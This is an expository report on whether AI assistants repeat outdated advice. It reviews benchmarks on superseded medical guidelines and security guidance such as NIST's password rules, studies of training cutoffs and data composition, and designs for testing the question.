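Suppose a rubric of the same size for a password question gave five points, the most any item can carry, for not recommending regular password changes. An otherwise perfect answer that told the user to change passwords every 90 days would score 38 out of 43, or 88%, which is higher than GPT 5.0's average. If the experts hadn't thought to list regular changes as something to avoid, the same answer would score 100%.

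Presentation counts for more than the outdated tip in this example. Of the rubric's 43 points, 13 are for qualities such as getting to the point and keeping a professional tone. An answer with only current advice could score lower than an outdated one just because it was too long.

Averaging scores over repeated answers can also hide outdated advice. Kim and colleagues counted a question as well answered if its ten answers averaged at least 7. If nine answers scored 9 and the tenth scored 3 because it recommended regular password changes, the average would be 8.4. The question would count as well answered, although one user in ten would get the old advice.

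This doesn't mean that GPT 5.5 or GPT 5.0 gives outdated password advice. Their high scores make it unlikely that they often give badly wrong answers, and an assistant that gets nearly everything else right has probably learned a password rule from 2017. But the old rule could appear never or fairly often without contradicting the average scores, so finding out how often it appears requires reading the answers.

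### Old practices in code and settings

The closest thing to a recent test comparing old and new practice is in programming. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared code from nine downloadable models with answers posted on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. The tasks included storing users' passwords. A well-designed service keeps only a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. Older hashing methods, such as MD5, let a thief who steals the hashes test guesses very quickly. Experts now recommend deliberately slow methods such as bcrypt.

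All 41 of the models' samples for this task used a strong method, and none used an obsolete one. Of the six human answers, one used a strong method and one used an obsolete one. Six answers are too few for a decisive comparison, but the larger set of model samples shows that these models can consistently apply a current security practice even though code with the old one is still online.

The models did worse than people on some other tasks. When a program had to run a system command using text from a user, 42% of the models' samples contained a known risky pattern, compared with 14% of the samples written by people. Rashidi also gave models insecure code to repair. They succeeded 77% of the time, and when they failed, they often removed the insecure part without adding the proper protection. An assistant could make the same mistake with advice if it stopped recommending regular password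 changes but didn't mention a password manager.

These results don't show what advice AI assistants give ordinary users. Writing code to store passwords is a specific task with a widely accepted solution, while a question about how to stay safe online could be answered with any of dozens of tips. Rashidi also didn't test any GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

*How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?* (Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu, 2025) is less relevant than its title suggests. It tested how well models turn written password policies into settings files for Linux computers. It scored each file on whether it matched the requested policy, not on whether the policy was good. If the request called for a mixture of character types, a file that enforced the mixture was correct.

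The paper includes an example of how outdated advice can go unnoticed. Vaidya and colleagues worry that if a policy doesn't say how often passwords should expire, a model might choose 90 days in one file and 180 in another. They treat this as a consistency problem, since two computers on the same network would follow different rules. But under NIST's current guidelines, an organisation shouldn't require either interval, so even a model that consistently chose 90 days would be wrong.

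### Getting an answer from the existing data

None of these studies covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, and there appears to be no other published test of their everyday security advice. The newest models with results are GPT 5.5, Claude 4.7 and Gemini 3.1. Someone choosing an assistant today therefore has to guess from older versions, and the *HelpBench* comparisons suggest that such guesses can overestimate or underestimate the newer models.

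Meiklejohn and colleagues have published their questions, rubrics and scoring instructions, which a tester could reuse. The tester could go through the 450 rubrics, mark every statement that answers should avoid and that matches a row in the revision record, and run the corresponding questions on current models. Reporting the results for the marked statements separately would give a first measure of outdated advice.

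The *HelpBench* questions come from people with particular problems, such as a locked account or a suspicious email. Few of them invite general advice about passwords, so there may not be many that could draw out outdated password advice. The tester would probably need to add open requests, like "How do I keep my online accounts safe?", and check that each rubric penalises the outdated advice.

Prakash and colleagues also offer their rated answers to other researchers on request. Sorting GPT-4's answers to the general password questions into current, outdated, mixed and silent would take far less work than the original six months. It would give a rate of outdated advice for one 2024 model, rather than just a tag on 65 answers. Asking a current model the same questions would then show whether the old password advice has become rarer, which the published averages can't show.

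## What tests comparing old and new medical guidance have found

Medical researchers have run the kind of test that security lacks. They ask a model questions on which expert advice has changed and count how often it gives the old answer. Medicine suits this test because its guidelines come in dated editions. A medical society may publish a guideline in 2018 and replace it in 2024, so a tester doesn't have to guess at the old wording or decide when opinion shifted. Zeng and colleagues call guidelines an "unusually well-defined setting" for such comparisons.

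In the best-known test, eight models gave outdated answers to between 32% and 41% of questions, about the rate expected from random guessing. In a later test with a better design, GPT-5, the strongest model covered, chose the outdated answer 15% of the time.

### Reviews that changed their verdict

The 32% to 41% range comes from *Facts Fade Fast*, which used reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that gathers the studies on a medical question and judges what they show together. The researchers collected 16,501 review summaries published between 2000 and January 2024. They used a small GPT model to turn each summary into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information.

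MedChangeQA is a dataset of 512 medical questions whose verdicts changed when Cochrane updated its reviews. Two people, one of them a physician, checked all the verdicts by hand. One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeat urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers said that answering it would take larger and better studies. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly, so the verdict changed from "not enough information" to "supported".

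Eight models answered the 512 questions without search. The table compares them with three ways of answering that need no medical knowledge. The F1 scores are on a scale of 0 to 100 and average a model's performance over the three verdicts.

| Who or what answers | Gives the old verdict | F1 against old verdicts | F1 against latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
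| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | about 33 | about 33 |
| Always "not enough information" | 46.3% | 21.1 | 15.9 |
| Always "supported" | 29.7% | 15.3 | 20.1 |

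A random guess among the three possible verdicts matches the old one a third of the time. Always answering "not enough information" matches it on 237 of the 512 questions, or 46%, which is more than any of the models. A model that gave that answer half the time and guessed on the rest would match the old verdict about 40% of the time, as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 did. The paper's tables don't show how often each model chose each verdict, so readers can't tell how much of the result comes from caution.

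The best model's F1 score against the latest verdicts was 35.3, barely above guessing. On the full set of 16,501 questions, the same models scored between 36.5 and 45.7, where guessing would get about 32, so they do have some medical knowledge. Questions whose verdicts change are evidently much harder, perhaps because the evidence on them was never strong.

The researchers treat the gap between a model's F1 scores on the old and latest verdicts as a sign of how outdated its knowledge is. The gap ranges from 4.8 points in favour of the old verdicts, for Qwen 2.5, to 7.4 points in favour of the latest ones, for Llama 3.3. But a model could produce a gap of similar size just by always giving the same answer. Cochrane's verdicts tended to become firmer over time, so a model that always answered "supported" would score 4.8 points higher on the latest verdicts, and one that always answered "not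 enough information" would score 5.2 points higher on the old ones.

Many of the old verdicts weren't advice in the first place. Because every verdict in the dataset changed, the published totals show how:

- 237 went from "not enough information" to a firm verdict.
- 160 went from a firm verdict to "not enough information".
- 115 went from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round.

A model that repeats an old finding of "not enough information" is being too cautious, which is different from passing on withdrawn advice. The other 275 questions are closer to the case of password changes. Separate results for them would be much more useful than the overall figure.

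#### The models' own citations

The explanations that the models gave with their verdicts are better evidence of outdated knowledge. One question asked whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature babies. Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited a Cochrane review from 2014. That review did support probiotics, but its 2023 update called for more large, high-quality trials. A model that was only guessing wouldn't have named the right organisation and year. However, the example doesn't show that Mistral gave the old review more weight than the new one, because the models' training text ended in 2023 and may not have included the update.

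The word "Cochrane" appeared in 901 of DeepSeek V3's answers to the full set, 783 of Mistral's and two of GPT-4o's, which usually referred to "studies" in general. The researchers report that many of the Cochrane reviews the models cited were about ten years old and that, among the many answers they read, outdated references were the most common explanation for wrong verdicts. They don't say how many of the cited reviews Cochrane had since updated. A model can also add a citation to an answer it reached some other way, so an outdated reference may not have caused the wrong verdict.

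The models also scored lower on newer reviews. Averaged over five models, F1 was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Training that ended in 2023 can't explain a drop that began years earlier, and the researchers note that older reviews appear more often in the one training collection they could search. But nearly three-quarters of the reviews in the full set had never been updated, so the drop shows that the models had learned less about recent reviews, not necessarily that they were repeating old ones.

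### Old and new guidelines side by side

Guan and colleagues avoided several of these problems in TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions. They started with successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. One language model picked out recommendations that had changed, and another checked that the old and new versions concerned the same patients and the same decision. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

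One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with diabetes, a fatty liver and a waist of 87 cm. Her body mass index (BMI), which compares weight with height, is 24.2. She doesn't have obesity under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline, which required a BMI of at least 25. The 2024 definition is also based on body fat and its effects on health, and she has obesity under it. The question names the society and the year 2024, so it is clear which edition applies.

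The table shows seven of the 14 models the researchers tested. The last column is the outdated share, which for GPT-5 is 15.05 ÷ (15.05 + 70.69), or 17.6%.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Either wrong answer | "I don't know" | Outdated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 14.4% |
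| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 3.6% | 33.6% |

The rows for the GPT models don't add up to 100% because about 9% of their answers were invalid.

GPT-4o's results show why the outdated share is useful. GPT-4o gave the old answer only half as often as GPT-5, but it also said "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions. When it did choose between the old and new answers, it chose the new one only slightly more often than GPT-5 did. With 721 questions, a three-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

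All 14 models had an outdated share of about a third or less. Random guessing would give 50%, since it would pick the old and the current answer equally often. So these models, including small ones, clearly favoured the current recommendation.

#### Are the old answers just errors?

A model that made random mistakes would choose the outdated answer about as often as each of the wrong ones. All 14 models chose the outdated answer more often than the average wrong one. GPT-5 chose the outdated answer 15.1% of the time and each wrong answer about 1.4% of the time on average, a ratio of more than ten to one. The ratio was 3.6 to one for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.4 to one for Gemma-3-4B, the lowest of the 14.

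Memory of the old guideline is one possible reason. Another is that some of the wrong answers are easy to rule out. A sample question asks how a radiotherapy department should replace its paper safety checklists, and one wrong answer is to automate everything, remove human verification and skip the formal risk analysis. Someone who had never read a radiotherapy guideline would reject that answer, and could then be left choosing between the old and new recommendations.

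Elimination of this kind could explain all of GPT-5's outdated answers. Suppose it could identify the current recommendation for just over half of the questions, and on another 30% it ruled out both wrong answers and guessed at random between the outdated and current ones. It would then pick the outdated answer about 15% of the time and the current one about 70% of the time, which matches its actual results. A fairer comparison would need wrong answers as believable as the outdated one, such as a recommendation from another country's guideline.

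The label "outdated" is also uncertain, because some of the outdated answers in TempoMed-Bench may come from a document that nobody withdrew. When Zeng and colleagues reused the guideline series for their own test, they found that neighbouring documents weren't always successive editions of one guideline, so they kept only the pairs with clear signs that the later document updated or replaced the earlier one. TempoMed-Bench's check on patients and decisions should still have caught the worst mismatches.

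### Newer guidelines and the training cutoff

In TempoMed-Bench, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. The questions cover current guidelines from 2008 to 2026, including some published after a model's training ended. If accuracy on questions about those later guidelines only continued the same gentle decline, the models must have answered many of them without having read the guideline.

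*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* reports a similar result for hepatitis B. It describes five patients for whom the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommend different treatment. The researchers questioned GPT-4 a few days after the 2024 guideline came out, so it couldn't have learned the new text in training. Seven physicians still rated its unaided answers 51% coherent with the new guideline. New guidelines often draw on trials published years earlier, which a model may have learned about. A model may therefore agree with current guidance without having learned the revision itself.

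*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* reports the sharp change that Guan and colleagues didn't find. Its 363 multiple-choice questions cover recommendations that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guidelines. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, whose training text was recent enough to include the later version, all scored above 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training ended before they could include it, did significantly worse.

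The two weaker models are also older and less capable in general, so the cutoff may not fully explain their results. Comparing one model's answers on older and newer guidelines separates the effect of the cutoff from that of general capability better than comparing different models does.

The subject probably matters too. Few medical topics have had as much coverage as COVID-19, so the revised advice would have appeared many times in the training data of a model trained in 2024. TempoMed-Bench includes guidelines on less-covered subjects, such as a rare digestive tumour, where a revision might appear in one journal and a handful of later papers. Models may learn a famous revision almost completely and an obscure one hardly at all, which would produce a sharp change in the COVID-19 test and a gradual one in TempoMed-Bench.

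### Do models know when the advice changed?

Guan and colleagues asked for the old advice by changing only the year in each question, for example from 2024 to 2022 for the Korean woman, which made the outdated answer correct. GPT-5 got 37.7% of these altered questions right, compared with 79.7% of the originals in the same run. GPT-4.1 fell from 78.1% to 27.4%. GPT-5's 79.7% is nine points higher than its score in the table above, perhaps because this run used only one version of each question.

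The researchers suggest that training may make models forget older guidance. The models may instead have retained it but given too little weight to the year. The year did affect some of GPT-5's answers. It chose the current answer on 79.7% of the original questions, so it chose the old one on at most 20.3%. When the year was changed, it chose the old answer on 37.7%, which means the year changed its answer on at least 17% of the questions. By the same reasoning, the year changed at least 5% of GPT-4.1's answers.

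The researchers also tested when a model switches from the old recommendation to the new one. They took guidelines with exactly two versions and, for every year from 2000 to 2026, asked the model whether it agreed with each recommendation, according to the latest guideline on or before that year. A model that handled dates well would agree with the old recommendation until the year of the revision and with the new one from then on.

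GPT-5 got 3.6% of the changes right. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/55, so the experiment evidently covered 55 changes, of which GPT-5 got two right. The table gives the results as counts.

| Pattern of answers | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched in the right year | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switched in the wrong year | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
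| Favoured the new advice in every year | 7 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Favoured the old advice in every year | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Agreed with both in every year | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 29 |
| Rejected both in every year | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| No clear pattern | 43 | 35 | 27 | 32 | 19 |

This is a strict test. Each change involves 54 answers, two for each of 27 years. A model that got each answer right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 54 right for only about 6% of the changes.

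The expected answers are also questionable. The paper expects the model to agree with the old recommendation in every year before the revision, but the oldest superseded guideline in TempoMed-Bench dates from 2001, so none of the old guidelines existed in 2000. A model that declined to agree for that year would be right, but its answers would not match the expected pattern. The 3.6% is good evidence that GPT-5 seldom produces a clean switch, but it probably overstates how confused the model is about dates.

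#### Behind the times, or no sense of time?

These results suggest two different explanations. One is that models keep giving old guidance after experts have replaced it. Their falling accuracy on newer guidelines and their tendency to favor outdated answers both support this. The other is that models mostly retain the newest version in their training data but contain little information about when it took effect. That would explain why they do so much worse on questions about the guidance for an earlier year.

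More of the evidence fits the second picture. All 14 models chose the current recommendation far more often than the outdated one. In the year-by-year experiment, each of the five models had more cases where it favoured the new advice in every year than cases where it favoured the old advice in every year, though for Qwen2.5-7B the difference was a single case. GPT-5 had no cases where it favoured the old advice in every year. Models do seem to lag on recent and little-known revisions, but the stronger models don't lag on a typical one.

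MedGemma-4B fits neither pattern. For 29 of the 55 changes, it agreed with both the old and new recommendations in every year, so it may tend to agree with any recommendation it is given. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in larger models. They took 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a false "outdated" version of each. Across thousands of invented patient cases, GPT-4o endorsed the current advice 90% of the time but rejected the false version only 39.5% of the time. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 92% and 27.8%.

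The researchers made up the old versions themselves, so the models can't have been recalling superseded guidelines. This means that a model's agreement with an old recommendation doesn't show that the model learned it. The loaded question about 90-day password changes has the same problem.

### When the answer key is out of date

A model can also lose marks on an older test for giving current advice. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on recent recommendations from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a group of US cancer centres, and then gave it an older test called MedGUIDE. Its score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on liver cancer, where the guidance hadn't changed, but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the most common type of lung cancer, where the guidance had changed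 a great deal.

The lung cancer result looks like a failure because the test's answer key was largely outdated. On a newer test with current answers, the retrained model's lung cancer score rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

This makes some of the other scores hard to interpret. On the outdated lung cancer answer key, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.6%. A high score here could mean that a model still gives a lot of superseded advice, that the test's answers were in its training data, or that many of the old answers are still correct. Huang and colleagues leave these scores out of their rankings. Anyone testing security advice should be just as wary of a question set written before August 2025, when NIST raised its minimum password length.

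### What carries over to security advice

The method of these medical tests applies to security advice better than their numbers do. GPT-5's outdated share of 17.6% on medical guidance doesn't show how often it gives old password advice, because some differences between medical and security revisions would raise the figure and others would lower it.

Journals publish medical guidelines under the name of a society, usually with a year, and the PubMed database indexes them. A model trained on that text has a fair chance of connecting a recommendation with its date and of being trained on the newer version in the same format as the old. NIST publishes its guidelines in a similar way, but most people get their security advice from help pages, workplace policies and news articles, many of them undated. A model trained on that mixture could keep repeating old security advice for longer than old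 medical advice.

However, the revised advice on password changes is much older and better known than most changes in specialist medicine. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) compares how models handle settled medical reversals, made years before the models were trained, and recent ones, made near the end of training or later. The password revision belongs with the settled reversals. If the COVID-19 results are a guide, a current model has probably learned it, because it was widely reported. NIST's 15-character minimum, from 2025, is closer to the recent reversals.

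The typical medical revision is also a different kind of change. Of the 1,709 that Zeng and colleagues collected, 541 added a recommendation. Only 75 removed one without a substitute and 73 replaced one with something substantially different, together less than 9%. Another 149 changed how strong or certain a recommendation was, much as NIST did when it changed "SHOULD NOT" to "SHALL NOT". These changes may be especially easy to get wrong. Even when given the new evidence, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely kept outdated content in 10.7% of its answers about them, compared with 3.0% for additions.

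TempoMed-Bench uses only forced-choice questions that name the guideline and its year, so a model that scores well could still include outdated advice in a list of tips.

A security tester could borrow the design and fix its main weakness by choosing a revision that involves a number. The question might be: "Under the NIST guidelines issued in 2025, what is the minimum length for a password that is the only thing protecting an account?" The options would be 8, 10, 12 and 15 characters, along with "I don't know". The outdated answer is 8, the current one is 15, and both 10 and 12 are plausible. Changing the year to 2017 and specifying a password that the user chose would make 8 correct, which would test whether the model gives the right answer for each date. Few security revisions involve both a number and a date, so this would yield only a handful of questions.

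## Finding out why an assistant gives the old answer

A tester can often find out why an assistant gives outdated advice by changing one thing at a time, such as how long ago the advice was revised or the form of the question, and seeing when the old advice appears. A single outdated answer isn't enough to show the cause.

### The training cutoff

A tester can check whether the model's cutoff causes the old answers by sorting the items in the revision record into three groups: those revised years before the cutoff, those revised within about a year before it, and those revised after it. If missing text is the cause, the old answers should fall mostly in the third group, with some in the second. For GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff is April 30, 2026, the 2017 advice on password changes belongs in the first group and NIST's 15-character minimum, from August 2025, in the second.

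The length rule is also a useful marker because the 2017 edition, the 2024 draft and the final text each give a different version. A model that gives the draft version has probably learned from text written after August 2024, but from little or nothing about the final rule. An answer of "eight" is harder to interpret, because many websites still use that minimum and a model could have learned it from any of many sources.

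The cutoff a company announces can also be misleading. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured how well several open models predicted the text of each version, and called the month a model predicted best its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

One model, RedPajamas, had a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training text, but it best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in that text were versions from before 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that this happened because new collections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contain many old pages, and because the software meant to remove duplicates missed many near-identical copies.

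Copies can remain in the training data even when a developer tries to exclude the original. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still best matched Wikipedia articles from around January 2020 because other sites had reproduced them. Similarly, if a university deleted its old password page, the next model could still learn from copies elsewhere.

These are old models, but *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) still describes effective cutoffs as often lagging behind the reported ones. It also cites 2025 research in which accuracy fell substantially on material from 2020 to 2024, and fell faster after the cutoff, even when the models could consult retrieved documents. The lag isn't universal. *LLMLagBench*, which estimates cutoffs from a model's answers about dated events, found that Grok-4 did well on events up to late 2024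 and then began refusing to answer.

Even a long lag can't explain old advice on password changes. RedPajamas was nearly four years behind its copy of Wikipedia. A model with a 2026 cutoff and the same lag would match the web of 2022, five years after NIST changed its advice. But a lag of only a year could explain why a model misses the 15-character rule.

### How much old text there is

The lag that Cheng and colleagues found depends partly on how many copies of each version are in the training data. Several other models in their study were trained on the Pile, a collection that included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Those models' effective cutoffs were close to March 2020. When a version of the same model was trained on the collection with the duplicates removed, its effective cutoff was earlier. The extra copies of the newest version had evidently helped offset the older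 ones.

The medical study *Facts Fade Fast* looked for a similar effect in Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the model OLMo 2. The name of Cochrane's journal appears in Dolma 144,493 times. The researchers also searched for the title of every review in their dataset and found that the average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. They suggest that older reviews have had longer to spread across the web, so models may learn them more firmly.

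That would fit the fall in accuracy on newer medical guidelines, but it is only a correlation. The researchers didn't report whether a model did worse on the reviews with fewer mentions. Older reviews may differ in other ways, for instance by covering more common treatments. Counting titles also can't distinguish an old review from an update that kept the same title, or a page that relies on a review from a page that criticises it.

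OLMo 2's results don't support the idea either. It was the only one of the eight models whose training text the researchers could search, and it gave the old verdict on 32.0% of the changed questions, the lowest share of any model and about what guessing would produce.

Other studies find a link between how much text supports a claim and how often models recall it, but they don't show what causes the link. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), models were more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in the training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) covers questions with two verified but competing accounts. The larger the gap in the number of documents supporting each account, the more often models recalled only the dominant one. When the less common account had one standard deviation more documents, models recalled both accounts 15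 percentage points more often.

For password advice, this suggests that publishing more pages with the new rule could help even if the old pages stay online. But an assistant could recall both rules without identifying which one is current, and so give more mixed answers.

#### Experiments that control the proportions

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of quantity from every other difference between old and new pages. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. In some training sets, all the incorrect solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule.

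When incorrect solutions that followed the false rule were as common as correct ones, the models showed no clear preference. When the false rule made up 60% of the data, the models gave the incorrect solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% this rose to 90% of pairs. Random mistakes had less influence. When they were as common as correct solutions, the largest of the main models gave the correct solution 59% of the probability and all the possible random errors together 41%.

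Outdated advice is more like the consistent false rule than like random mistakes, because thousands of pages repeat it in much the same form. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a large majority of old pages can pull a model towards the old rule. But the models were small and trained on artificial text, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. The text also lacked pages explaining that the old rule was wrong and what replaced it, which are common on the web.

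The order of training data can matter as well as its quantity. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, created records for 25,000 invented people. Some details, such as a person's employer, changed between 2000 and 2024. They trained models on the same records in different orders. A model trained on each person's records in date order learned the latest facts and forgot earlier ones, while one trained on shuffled records could answer questions about any period, as long as the question named the year.

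People seldom name a year when they ask for advice. In this experiment, Zhao and Zhu tried shuffling the older records and putting the recent ones in date order. Of all the orders they tried, only this one did well both on questions about a past year and on undated questions about the present. They then briefly trained Google's Gemma 2 9B further on text arranged in a similar way, and its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. Some of that gain probably came from seeing the facts again, regardless of order. Still, the experiment with invented people shows that the order of the training text can change a model's answers even when the amount of old and new text stays the same.

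#### If a model copied the proportions

Suppose nine in ten pages on a topic give the old rule and the rest give the new one. A model that copied those proportions would give the old rule in 90% of its answers, while a model that always chose the most common version would give it in all of them.

Measured rates are far lower. GPT-5's outdated share on changed medical guidelines was 17.6%, and none of the other 13 models in that test went much above a third. To get from 90% down to 17.6%, each new page would have to count about 42 times as much as an old one:

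**0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 42) = 0.176**

The nine-in-ten split is invented, and nobody has counted the old and new pages behind those medical questions. But even if the pages were evenly divided, each new page would need nearly five times the weight of an old one to give the same result. So unless new pages greatly outnumber old ones, something besides the number of pages must affect the answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* notes that developers often give extra weight to curated, high-quality sources. The medical questions also named the guideline and the year, which gives the model more information than "How do I keep my accounts safe?"

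Model size may be another factor. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared Qwen models and found that the larger ones agreed more with up-to-date answers and less with the outdated ones in older tests. It conjectures that this is because the larger models had more training data and so more recent information.

A tester can look for the effect of quantity directly by using an open model such as OLMo 2, whose training text anyone can search. For each item in the revision record, the tester would count the pages that give the old rule and the pages that give the new one, then check whether the outdated share rises with the proportion of old pages. The tester would also need to read a sample of the pages, because "change your password every 90 days" also appears in articles telling people not to. The result would still be a correlation, but it would be more direct evidence than the Cochrane count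 because it would compare old and new advice on the same subject.

### Old advice on new pages

Much of the text that gives outdated advice is recent. In *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions*, Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues (2025) read the published password policies of 135 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada. They checked the policies again in May 2025, almost eight years after NIST advised against requiring regular password changes and mixed character types.

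| Practice | Required for everyone | Required for some | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular password changes | 27% | 10% | 13% |
| Mixed character types or similar rules | 46% | 10% | 13% |

About half of the institutions therefore still required or recommended regular password changes. The researchers found no published policy on this for most of the others, so the true figure could be higher. The sample came from the top of national rankings, and Apthorpe and colleagues expect less well-resourced colleges to do worse. Once a year was by far the most common interval, so testers have reason to watch for "change your passwords every year" as well as the 90-day version.

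Some institutions had heard about the revision and kept the practice anyway. One explained on a page that it was introducing password changes, even though they were "No Longer Considered Best-Practice", because they limit how long an attacker can use a compromised account. Others may not have heard about the revision. Apthorpe and colleagues lean towards that explanation for at least part of the problem, because dropping scheduled changes would save time for users and IT staff. This is an inference, as they didn't interview the people who wrote the policies.

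The study also shows how easily a simplified history spreads. Citing an exam preparation book, it says that NIST's 2004 guideline advised users to change their passwords regularly, but the guideline itself sets no interval. A model could learn from such accounts that NIST once had a firm rule, even when they describe the current rule correctly.

News coverage can turn one old warning into many new pages. In The Hacklore Newsletter's *Holiday Travel Hacklore Update* (2026), Bob Lord traces articles from the 2025 holiday season in *USA Today*, *Forbes*, the *Austin American-Statesman* and *ZDNet* to a March 2025 Transportation Security Administration post about airport Wi-Fi and USB ports. Lord also points to a Federal Communications Commission page for international travellers, dated November 25, 2025, that tells people to avoid banking on public Wi-Fi and to change the passwords on all their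 devices when they get home.

The Hacklore Newsletter's *Hacklore, the Valentine’s Day Edition* (2026) reports that a Better Business Bureau office warns against filing taxes on public Wi-Fi. It also describes a new tip from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, to switch off the home router before going on holiday.

The bodies that issued most of these tips haven't withdrawn them, so the tips aren't strictly outdated. But they show why a later training cutoff may not help much. A model trained in 2026 can learn the old warnings from pages only months old, and a developer who gave more weight to recent text would also give more weight to those pages.

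#### Is marketing part of the problem?

Another possible reason is that the training text contains too much marketing material compared with security research, much of which is behind paywalls. Prakash and colleagues, who found old password rules in answers from three 2024 models, suggest this because some answers resembled the language on product websites. They call it a hypothesis that "cannot be confirmed", because the companies don't disclose their training text.

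The idea fits some of their other findings better than it fits password changes. Nineteen answers oversold security products. Gemini, for example, produced the claim that a good VPN protects people from phishing, a claim VPN companies have an obvious reason to make. It is less clear who profits from telling people to change their passwords. Paywalls are also a poor explanation for why the answers don't reflect NIST's revision, since the guidelines are free to read. A tester could search an open collection such as Dolma for copies of the old tip and record what kind of site each one comes from.

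### Advice the model has learned but doesn't use

A model may have learned the current advice and still give the old advice when nobody asks about the change. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, measured how often something similar happens with facts. They collected 8,746 cases in which one person replaced another in a position such as head of state, chief executive or head coach. For each case, they compared the probabilities that four open models gave to the old and new names, first after a plain question and then after one that included a date.

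When the question didn't include a date, every model gave the old name the higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases. The researchers then kept only the cases in which a model gave the new name a reasonable probability once the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of those, the model favoured the old name without the date and the new name with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened in 596 cases, roughly one in eight of all the cases in which it had favoured the old name. For the smallest model, it was about one in fifty. The models did sometimes fail to use newer knowledge, but this explained only a small part of their old answers.

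In these cases, putting a date in front of the question in a slightly different way brought out the new name 61% to 81% of the time. Those rates are high partly because the researchers had selected cases in which a dated question worked. Telling the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked only 15% to 42% of the time. These were base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into an assistant, so an assistant might follow the instruction better.

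The conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, a few years before the larger models came out. This may not mean they are less common for the 2017 password revision, because universities still publish the old rule, whereas a former chief executive soon drops out of the news. A model also has to bring up advice in a longer piece of writing, rather than just give a name. The closest evidence on this comes from medicine, where GPT-5.6 Sol recognised nearly all the revisions but didn't always apply them fully.

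#### Comparing a question with a task

None of the published security tests compares how a model answers a direct question about a revision with what it writes in a document. A tester can make this comparison by asking the direct question about NIST and requesting the architecture firm's policy in separate conversations, ten times each. With the direct question, the tester should also ask when and why the advice changed, to detect lucky guesses.

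Suppose an assistant correctly describes the revision all ten times but includes a 90-day rule in six of the ten policies. It has learned the revision but isn't applying it. If it gets the direct question right only five times and gives vague or wrong dates, it probably never learned the revision properly.

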